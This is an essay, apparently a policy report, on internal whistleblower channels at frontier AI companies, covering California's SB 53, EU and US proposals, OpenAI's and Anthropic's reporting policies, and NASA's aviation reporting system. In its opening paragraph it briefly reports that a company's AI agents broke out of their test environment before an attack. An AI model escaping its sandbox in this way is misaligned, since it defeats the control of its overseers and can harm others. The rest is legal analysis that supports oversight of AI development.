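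The threshold concerns potential harm, so employees can report before any occurs, but it is still hard to apply. LawAI worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't calculate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt, and notes that hundreds of deaths spread over separate occasions might not count as a "single incident". In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if that employee had warned the government that the company's agents might break out of their test environment, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Under SB 53, the answer would depend on how much damage the employee could reasonably foresee. The law covers autonomous cyberattacks, but an intrusion into one company's servers might not injure anyone or cause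 a billion dollars in damage.

Jacob Coxon warned that competition between labs could end in human extinction. That harm is certainly large enough, but a court might not find it "specific".

### What the anonymous channel must do

A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously. It must update the employee monthly on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report or its response with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that report.

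A company can't send the required monthly updates to a reporter it can't contact, so a one-way web form is not enough. The channel needs something like a mailbox that the reporter can open with a code.

The quarterly rule may also put the reporter at risk. It refers to "the disclosures and responses" and does not mention a summary, so a cautious company might circulate the full text of each report. In the invented case, every officer and director would read that the reporter watched the test start, and one of them might remember who was in the room. The statute does not specify whether the company may remove such details first. In a good channel, the staff who receive a report would ask the reporter which parts they can pass on. A quarter is also too long to wait if the model's release is next week, but a company can tell its directors sooner.

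The exception for accused officers and directors relieves the company of the duty to show them the report, but does not forbid the company to do so. It also applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director. If she writes only that the company tested the wrong version, and the executive who approved the safety document is an officer, he will receive her report along with the other officers and directors. The reporting form should therefore ask whether any officer or director was involved, and company policy should bar anyone named from seeing the report.

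LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explain what makes a reporting process "reasonable", set any rules for confidentiality within it, or explicitly forbid companies to look for the person behind an anonymous report. If only covered employees can open the reporting form, the company already knows that the author belongs to a fairly small group.

### Honest belief and reasonable belief

The statute uses two standards of belief. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. Her grounds may be weak, as long as she honestly believes what she writes. But the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, meaning the facts she knows must make the belief a sensible one.

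LawAI identifies the resulting gap, which is that an employee can use the channel as the statute intends and may still have no claim if she is dismissed for it. Suppose a safety tester hears over lunch that a colleague ran the capability test on an old version. She honestly believes it and reports it without having seen the log. If the company works out who she is and dismisses her, a court may find that a remark at lunch did not give her reasonable cause, and she would have no claim under section 1107.1.

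"Reasonable cause" does not require the person reporting to be right. If she had seen a log entry showing the earlier version, and the evaluation team had repeated the test a week later without telling her, her belief would still have been reasonable. But an honest report without reasonable cause is not protected. This gap hurts people who have noticed something odd but can't check it, the people an internal channel is supposed to help most. A company can close it without waiting for the Legislature by promising in its own policy not to punish any honest report. However, a careless accusation can harm a colleague even if it is sincere, which is presumably why lawmakers require more than sincerity.

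The anti-retaliation clause also lists whom a covered employee may tell: the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and the general public are not on the list, so the clause would not protect current employees who speak to a newspaper. An outside firm that runs a company's hotline is not obviously on it either. A court might well read the list broadly, since the Legislature asked for the act to be construed liberally, but it is safer for every report to reach somebody who is plainly on the list.

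### Three people report the same test

How SB 53 treats the message in the invented case depends partly on what the test measured. Suppose it measured whether the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model", and the results, before or when it releases a new model. If the company tested only an earlier version, the employee can argue that it has not described an assessment of the model it released. If the company promised in its framework to test the final version, it has also failed to comply with the framework, and any claim that it did comply may be a materially false or misleading statement. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. If the company never promised to test the final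 version and disclosed that it had tested an earlier one, there may be no violation to report.

Suppose instead that the test measured how well the model helps a person break into computer networks. Cyberattacks count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker falls outside the definition, however much damage the hacker does. The company could argue that SB 53's rules about catastrophic risk did not apply to the test.

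The table covers the case where the test concerned biological weapons. Section 1102.5 in the table is California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force for everyone.

| Who reports | Clause that protects a report of a violation | Clause that protects a report of danger alone | Legal right to the anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | 1107.1(a)(2), and also 1102.5 | 1107.1(a)(1) | Yes, at a large frontier developer |
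| Software engineer with no safety duties | 1102.5 | None | Uncertain |
| Independent contractor | None | None | None |

The safety tester has the strongest position, although the danger clause may not help her much in this case, because testing the wrong version does not itself endanger anyone. She would need some reason to think the released model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a worrying result from the earlier version.

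The software engineer depends on section 1102.5, which, in FindLaw's text, covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of law. Here, that law would be SB 53 itself. If she can't point to a violation, she has no protection, even if she is right about the danger. LawAI thinks section 1102.5 would also protect her if she reported a violation through the internal channel, but adds that companies may not give all employees access to it.

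The screenshot could cause her trouble. Section 1102.5 does not restrict employers from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the company might argue that its test log contains some. Section 1107.1, which protects the tester, has no such exception. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people from trade-secret lawsuits if they pass material in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing them. A channel can reduce this danger by asking reporters to say where a record is instead of attaching a copy.

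Independent contractors have the least protection. An earlier version of SB 53 covered them, but an amendment removed them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. LawAI calls this a serious limitation, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. It suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Evaluators employed through a staffing agency may be better protected than freelancers, because Section 1102.5 also treats certain "client employers", businesses that obtain workers from a labour contractor, as employers.

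### What retaliation costs the company

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues and make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

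The shift in the burden of proof matters because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. An outsider cannot tell which account is true. To show retaliation in court, an anonymous reporter must also show that the company knew, or at least suspected, that she wrote the report.

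The financial penalty for retaliation is small. Section 1102.5 allows up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee who suffered the retaliation. That is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The wording limits the penalty to violations of section 1102.5, so it may not cover a company that punishes a tester for reporting a danger without alleging a legal violation. SB 53 also has a penalty of up to $1 million for breaches such as making a false statement about safety or failing to follow the framework, but it doesn't apply to retaliation or failure to provide a reporting channel. LawAI notes that damages may deter a company more, though the employee has to sue to get them.

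### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive (2019/1937) protects a much wider group. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for subcontractors. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. California's section 1102.5 covers family members who work for the same employer, though LawAI's comparison of SB 53 with the directive omits this. Under the directive, companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel.

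Whoever runs that channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months after that. A public authority that receives a report directly also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. California requires more frequent updates but sets no deadline for acknowledging the report.

The two systems also differ in how they protect the reporter's identity. Under the directive, staff who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone else without the reporter's explicit consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court proceedings. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as any other reporter. SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports but does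 not give a similar guarantee of confidentiality to employees who sign their reports. A company that operates in both places should accept anonymous reports and keep the identities of those who sign confidential.

The directive protects reports of breaches in listed areas of EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to violations of that act from 2 August 2026. The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it, but her motives do not matter. In some circumstances she may go public, for instance if the danger to the public is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time.

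The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act on 24 November 2025. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Article 87 did not yet apply during the tool's first eight months, so the directive protected early reporters only if their reports also concerned another area of law that it covered.

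Suppose the three people in the invented case work in Dublin. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and address their serious risks. If the tester, the engineer and the contractor have reasonable grounds to think that a test of the wrong version breached this duty, the directive protects all three. It would not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no EU rule, though SB 53 lets a covered employee make such a report. An employee in San Francisco could not safely rely on the directive to undo a dismissal in California, although the AI Office could still read her report.

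### Other states and Congress

New York protects more people and more kinds of report than California does. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law includes contractors and covers dangers to public health and safety, even a danger of significant harm to one person. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds safety duties for AI developers, and employees can use the general law to report breaches of them. Illinois has also protected reports of danger even when there is no legal violation since amendments to its Whistleblower Act took effect on 1 January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does so. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. It has also passed a frontier-safety law, SB 315. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect AI employees who disclose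 problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The reporter would need a reasonable belief, but there is no requirement of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the act itself by unanimous consent in late September,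 and that it was still pending on 5 November. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Legal 500 says the act would cover independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage only to the defence-bill version.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The draft included whistleblower protections. They later split it into separate bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, one clause of the act would stop states from imposing new duties on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary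 names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. It lists no whistleblower section.

The July version could therefore remove some of the rules whose breaches employees can now report. If SB 53's duty to publish test results disappeared, a safety tester could not report a breach of it. Section 1107.1 might still protect her if she reported a danger, because it is an employment rule and not obviously a transparency rule, but a court might have to decide. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so the software engineer could report a breach of the federal rules that replaced California's.

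Supporters of a national standard argue that companies can't easily follow different rules in 50 states. Fiefia replied at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The argument has since moved in the states' favour. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline, but not yet the full text, that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Democrats will control both chambers from January. For now, a Californian channel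 still has to satisfy SB 53.

### Narrow and broad coverage

One argument for a narrow channel is that its reports should be better informed. LawAI accepts that people responsible for safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge a risk. A specialist who knows that the evaluation team often repeats its tests may check for a second log before accusing anyone. A narrow channel also gives fewer people a protected reason to handle trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and leaves investigators more time for each report. The high threshold for harm has a similar purpose. SB 53 is meant for catastrophes, and its drafters wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

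Advocates of broad coverage answer that the people who see a problem are often not the people formally responsible for it. The engineer who packages the model for release may be the first to notice that its version number differs from the one in the safety document, and a contractor may have run the test. Sayidali and colleagues repeat the "Right to Warn" letter's point that many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They also argue that "substantial and specific danger" is a familiar standard. Federal law has used it for government employees for decades, and courts have not read it to require employees to foresee a catastrophe before speaking.

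The disagreement is mostly about whether a broad channel would fill up with mistaken or trivial reports. Neither LawAI nor Sayidali and colleagues give figures on this. But excluding people is a crude way to prevent it, because a job title is a poor guide to what someone has seen. The channel's staff can instead ask each reporter how she knows what she claims, and deal first with those who saw something themselves. Opening the channel to everyone also enlarges the group of people who could have written any given report, perhaps from 60 to 3,000.

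I therefore expect a well-designed channel to accept safety concerns from all employees and contractors, without asking them to show that anyone broke a law or that more than 50 people might be hurt.

The company would have to back an open invitation to report with its own promise of protection, because the law protects some of the people invited only for certain reports and others not at all. For contractors, the promise belongs in the contract, where they can enforce it. Without that promise, a contractor who trusts the invitation may find out only after losing the work that no statute covered her.

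## Choosing who receives and investigates reports

The first person to open a report decides what kind of report it is, whom to ask about it and who else will see it. SB 53 lets the company choose that person. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their rules for an outsider to see how a report gets from its sender to the board. OpenAI's compliance staff make the first decision on a safety report, while Anthropic lets the reporter choose among senior leaders.

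### OpenAI's route

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, still the version on its website in July, sorts reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, the legal department, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline. For safety concerns, OpenAI recommends ordinary discussion at work, but staff can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance runs the Integrity Line, so both options lead to the same team.

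At OpenAI, Compliance reviews a safety concern with people who know the subject. It may take no further action if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with the decision. It may also pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises the company's leaders on the risks of its models), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not specify which concerns must reach the board. The Safety Advisory Group can't settle a matter by itself. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group.

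Under these rules, the message in the invented case could count as a report of either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it lists an intentional breach of a safety policy, or any breach of the law, as misconduct. The log shows the employee which version the team tested but not whether anybody chose it on purpose, so someone in Compliance has to guess.

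That guess determines which process the report gets. For misconduct, OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case, and an investigator then collects documents and interviews people. A safety concern gets a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, and the policy mentions no conflict check for it. Compliance could treat the message as misconduct until it has seen the test records. The report would then get the more thorough process, but an evaluation team would be under investigation for what may be a mislabelled file.

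At the end of a misconduct case at OpenAI, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager", and they agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough. It isn't clear who the appropriate manager would be if the report accuses someone near the top of the company.

### Anthropic's route

In December 2025, Anthropic published narrower rules, which covered only reports of suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct fell under unpublished policies, as AIWI noted in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff sent anonymous reports through software from NAVEX, a hotline supplier. The reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Jared Kaplan, who was responsible for implementing the policy. Reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president.

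Anthropic revised these rules internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. Its public log of policy changes listed no later revision as of the start of July. Staff can now report by email as well as through the hotline. The Integrity and Compliance team handles incoming reports, and a reporter can choose a senior leader other than the RSO to receive the report.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the list of recipients to include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic also commits to investigate each report promptly and to keep a record of the report and the findings. The board must receive quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

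The February revision also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, and these conversations do not count as reports. This is sensible up to a point, because people ask more questions if asking does not open a case against a colleague. But if the employee informally mentions the version mismatch to the RSO and he says he will look into it, she may believe she has reported it. Anthropic's promises to investigate, keep a record and update the board apply only to reports, so a leader who hears such a concern should ask her whether she wants to make it a report, and write down her answer.

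### Why the companies prefer discussion

OpenAI says it is often best for staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels because resolving them is "a high context endeavor". People who know the model and the launch plan can quickly tell whether a concern is justified. The company also wants to hear about problems early and learn from them.

This argument is quite persuasive in the invented case. The head of the evaluation team might reply within five minutes that the team repeated the test on Thursday, and link to the result. A formal report could take weeks to reach the same answer and leave the evaluators wondering which colleague had accused them.

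Once an employee has asked about the version in a meeting, she can't easily report the same subject anonymously a week later, because her colleagues will probably remember who asked. A company that tells staff to try discussion first is in effect telling them to give up much of the hotline's protection before they use it. OpenAI reduces this problem by letting staff go to Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time". An employee who expects a hostile answer should probably do that first.

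AIWI doubts that internal reporting is safe at all. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for reports of financial misconduct. About 75% of the people whose reports led to its successful cases in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases it documented. But if most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so even if internal reporting adds no risk. The gap between 75% and 95% does suggest some added risk, but the figures describe different groups, and neither comes from AI companies.

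In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI warns people inside the labs about the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision. The Court held that the main federal financial whistleblower law does not protect people from retaliation if they reported to their employer but not to the SEC. SB 53 does protect some internal reports, but an employee who thinks a false safety document from the company also misled its investors may have a reason to tell the SEC as well as the hotline.

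### Conflicts of interest at each recipient

A manager can usually answer fastest and may be the only person who knows why the team ran the test when it did. SB 53 also protects reports made to a person with authority over the employee. But the manager may have set the test schedule, decides the reporter's next pay rise, and knows his staff well enough to guess who wrote an unsigned report about their work.

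In 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but three months later it dismissed the employee too, saying she had spread false information. The case had no connection to AI safety, but it shows what can happen when nobody outside the accused manager's part of the company has to answer a complaint.

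The legal department can recognise a breach of SB 53 and make sure nobody deletes the records, but its client is the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised this objection to OpenAI's earlier policy, under which reports went through the same legal team that would defend the company against them. The National Whistleblower Center advises whistleblowers to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. If a reporter later sues over retaliation, the company may also claim that its lawyers' discussions of her report are privileged and withhold them from her. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not promised to refrain from this.

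A compliance team handles reports as part of its normal work and has less reason to treat one as the start of a lawsuit. But it still answers to the company's executives, and few compliance officers can read an evaluation log, so they have to ask an expert. For a dangerous-capability test, the obvious expert is someone on the team that ran it. OpenAI says that Compliance consults "relevant subject matter experts", but AIWI could not tell whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. For this report, Compliance would need an engineer who can read the log and had no part in the test or the release.

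OpenAI also lists its security investigators as possible recipients, and they may lead a misconduct case. They are a poor choice for reports with screenshots attached, because they also look for leaks. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes moving confidential material and using unapproved communication channels, and the security team asked the three researchers dismissed in October to unlock their phones. Even if the investigators treat every reporter fairly, an employee holding an internal log is unlikely to take it to them.

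The officer who owns the safety framework has a conflict of interest even if nobody accuses him of anything. Anthropic's RSO approves decisions to develop and release models, oversees how the company carries out its safety policy, interprets the policy in unclear cases, and receives reports that the company broke it. Suppose he receives a report that the evaluation team tested an earlier version of the model than the one released. He may have approved the release because of that test. He also has the authority to rule that the policy requires a test of "the model" and that two versions a week apart are the same model. Even if that ruling were right, he would be clearing his own decision. Still, probably no one else would understand the report as quickly or be better placed to delay a release because of it. That makes him worth consulting once he has disclosed his part in the decision, but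 it doesn't justify making him the only recipient.

A board committee is outside the management chain and can overrule an executive. But its members work part-time and depend on staff for information. If Compliance decides which concerns to pass on, the directors may never learn that a report was made. AIWI criticises OpenAI for giving reporters no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, even if they disagree with the outcome.

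An outside ombudsperson, who receives complaints but works for neither side, is in principle the most independent recipient, but companies often use the term for something weaker. In its winter 2025 scores, the Future of Life Institute gave full marks under "Ombudsperson Channel" for a reporting line run by an outside service provider. Such a provider may only pass messages to the company, so someone at the company is still the first to judge the report. A real ombudsperson would judge the report and would need the right to see the test records. The company would have to grant that right, because OpenAI (2026), like its competitors, still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets outside legally protected disclosures. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help the employee decide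 whether the version mismatch matters, but the expert couldn't confirm the mismatch without seeing the log.

The company would also be paying the ombudsperson. Anthropic has addressed a similar problem in its requirements for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Those reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their revenue should not depend entirely on AI companies. An ombudsperson could meet the same conditions, but Anthropic has not applied them to the people who receive its staff's reports.

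### When the report accuses its usual recipient

Suppose the log shows that an engineer told the officer in charge of the safety framework about the mismatch, and that the officer signed the safety document two days later. The employee wants to report the officer, who normally receives such reports.

Under Anthropic's December 2025 rules, her report would have gone to the president. Anthropic now promises to send any report about the RSO's own behaviour to at least one director, which is better because the president is an executive too. But the promise does not bar the RSO from also receiving the report, and it works only if somebody notices that the report is about him. If the employee writes only that the company tested the wrong version, she has made an ordinary report, and it may go to the RSO. If she doesn't know who signed the document, her best choice is the executive who doesn't report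 to the RSO, though that person may have wanted the release as much as he did.

OpenAI's policy contains no separate route for accusations against senior leaders. Such a report would go to Compliance. Compliance could and should take it straight to the Safety and Security Committee, but it could also send it to "senior leadership", which may include the accused officer. If the report accused the head of Compliance, both of OpenAI's dedicated routes for safety concerns would lead to that person's own team. The employee could instead report the matter as misconduct to HR or the legal department, or use the California Attorney General's hotline, which the policy names.

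A company could handle the case with a few fixed steps:

1. The reporting form asks who approved the test, the safety document and the release, and accepts "I don't know".
2. If she doesn't know, a member of Compliance looks up the approvals before forwarding anything.
3. The system that stores the report blocks access for everyone on that list, and for their subordinates.
4. Compliance and one named director receive the report at the same time.
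5. The director appoints an investigator from outside the evaluation team and the accused officer's part of the company. The investigator obtains the full test records.
6. The officer sees the allegation and answers it before anyone reaches a finding against him.

The last step matters because, as Beccaria wrote of Venice, people can't defend themselves against accusations they haven't seen. It comes late so that nobody can alter the records first.

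These steps have two drawbacks. A reporter who thinks the board will be more sympathetic could accuse the officer just to bypass him, although a director can return a baseless accusation to the normal route. More seriously, each extra person who reads a report might recognise the reporter from the details. Saunders wanted reports to go to every director at once so that no single person could bury them, but two recipients who don't answer to each other already make a report fairly hard to bury, and a third adds less protection than the second did.

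### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy from 2024 and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. In January 2026, AIWI judged that the new 13-page version significantly or partly addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

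The critical improvements were the central role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For complaints such as retaliation or harassment, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI may give OpenAI too much credit for the deadlines, because OpenAI states them in its description of misconduct cases. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review ends.

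AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53. It found that OpenAI provides an anonymous channel, forbids retaliation and recognises the right to report outside the company, and it praised OpenAI for apparently opening the channel to all staff. It found no explicit commitment to four other things:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation;
- quarterly reports on the channel to officers and directors;
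- a yearly notice telling employees about their rights;
- a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

The law clearly requires the first two. The last is a valid criticism of the design, but it has weaker legal support. SB 53 excuses a company from showing a report to an accused officer but does not require a separate process.

Other gaps from the 2024 policy remain. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and the executives. OpenAI offers no appeal and does not make clear whether its promise against retaliation is legally binding. Its rule on consent to sharing a reporter's identity appears only in its EU appendix. OpenAI publishes nothing about how it measures the channel's performance.

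AIWI read a document and did not examine any cases. It accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to send a report has only the document to rely on.

### Other companies' policies and survey answers

Outsiders know much less about the other companies, and some of what they know comes from the companies' own answers to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire. The institute grades companies on these answers and on public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies replied in 2026, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answers about particular recipients come from the previous round, in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Alibaba entry in the table draws on the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing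 Policy Transparency* (2025).

| Company | Published rules | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but not the internal policies behind it | 2025: investigators can examine senior managers without approval. 2026: replied |
| Meta | At most fragments, according to AIWI | 2026: replied |
| xAI | None; it told the Institute that a private policy exists | 2025: same claim as Google DeepMind; reports go to the legal department, HR, a manager or an authority. 2026: no reply |
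| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's Code of Ethics, which sends reports to a Compliance Officer | 2026: no reply |
| Z.ai | None | 2025: skipped the whistleblowing questions. 2026: replied |
| DeepSeek | None | 2026: no reply |
| Mistral | At most fragments, according to AIWI | 2026: no reply |

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest available answer on independence, saying that their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. That answer was easy to give, and outsiders can't check it. xAI's answer is also hard to reconcile with its list of recipients, which includes no board member.

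A survey answer can also differ from a company's later policy. OpenAI told the Institute in 2025 that employees could report to a board member or board committee, but the policy it published two months later doesn't list the board as a recipient. The answer described the older policy, so it may have been accurate when OpenAI gave it.

The scores warrant the same caution. In winter 2025, the Institute gave Google ten out of ten for having a separate route for reports about senior executives, Anthropic seven, and OpenAI and Meta five each. But Google scored only two for how easily the people covered by its policy can find and read it, so outsiders have little means of checking the ten. None of the eight companies in that edition scored any points for an appeal process.

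The 2026 edition covers both labs' current policies. Its scores for protecting reports about AI safety are ten for Anthropic, nine for Google DeepMind, eight for Meta, six for OpenAI and zero for the other five companies. OpenAI's score is low partly because it received a zero for protecting reports to outside safety bodies and regulators. That zero seems inconsistent with OpenAI's policy, which tells staff they may take "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to the California Attorney General.

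The Institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A recipient there might investigate the wrong-version report well and then have to persuade the people who wanted the release to halt it.

Meta's score for safety protections rose from zero to eight between the two editions. The Institute still told the company to bring its culture into line with its policy, because Meta is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator has forbidden her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case concerns a book rather than an internal report, so it doesn't show how Meta treats people who report to Compliance. But Meta's employees may not make that distinction when they decide whether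 to trust the person who opens their reports.

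## Protecting the reporter's identity

A reporter who gives the recipient her name has to trust him to keep it secret, but he can then call her, ask how she came to see a log she cites, and check that her job gave her access to it. He can also warn her which details in the report would identify her, which is hard to do well without knowing who she is.

An anonymous reporter doesn't have to trust the recipient of her report to protect her identity. He never learns her name, so he can't reveal it through carelessness or under a court order. But he can reach her only when she returns to the channel's mailbox, and he has to judge her testimony without knowing how closely she was involved in the test she is reporting on.

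A report can change categories. The main safety reporting system in American aviation accepts reports with names on them and removes the names later.

### How NASA makes named reports anonymous

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

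The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such reports. It realised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

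1. The reporter fills in a form with a strip for her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the name still on it.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
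5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, it keeps no copy.
6. NASA removes any other identifying details, adds the most useful reports to a public database, and destroys the originals.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone, again with exceptions for crimes and accidents. It also gives reporters limited immunity. If the FAA learns about a pilot's violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

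- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it.

A pilot who reports a safety problem to NASA gets back the identification strip from his report as proof that he filed it. Exceptions to confidentiality remove his protection when the harm is most serious. If he reports a crash, NASA passes his name to the investigators.

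In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. It received 11,992 in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). The total since 1976 is over 2.3 million. Some pilots probably report mainly for the immunity, so these numbers don't show how many would trust NASA without it. The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA funds the system, so it is not neutral, but pilots' unions would have had good reason to publicise a breach.

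Knowing who the reporters are does not make their reports true. NASA tells readers that it does not verify or validate them.

### What an AI company could copy

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that when airlines run their own confidential programmes, fear of legal liability can distort investigations, reporters may not be frank about mistakes, and companies may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. The same could happen at OpenAI and Anthropic, where company staff handle the hotline reports. To adopt NASA's arrangement, a company would need an outside body to receive the reports, question the reporters and pass edited versions to the company.

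Editing out identifying details is harder in an AI lab than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, and NASA often replaces an airport's name with "ZZZ". But when NASA published a controller's plea for a review of a dangerous approach to Teterboro Airport in its August 2026 newsletter, it kept the airport's name, presumably because the warning would have been useless without it. An AI company can't correct a report about the wrong model version unless it knows which model and test the report concerns, but perhaps only a few dozen people knew the test's result.

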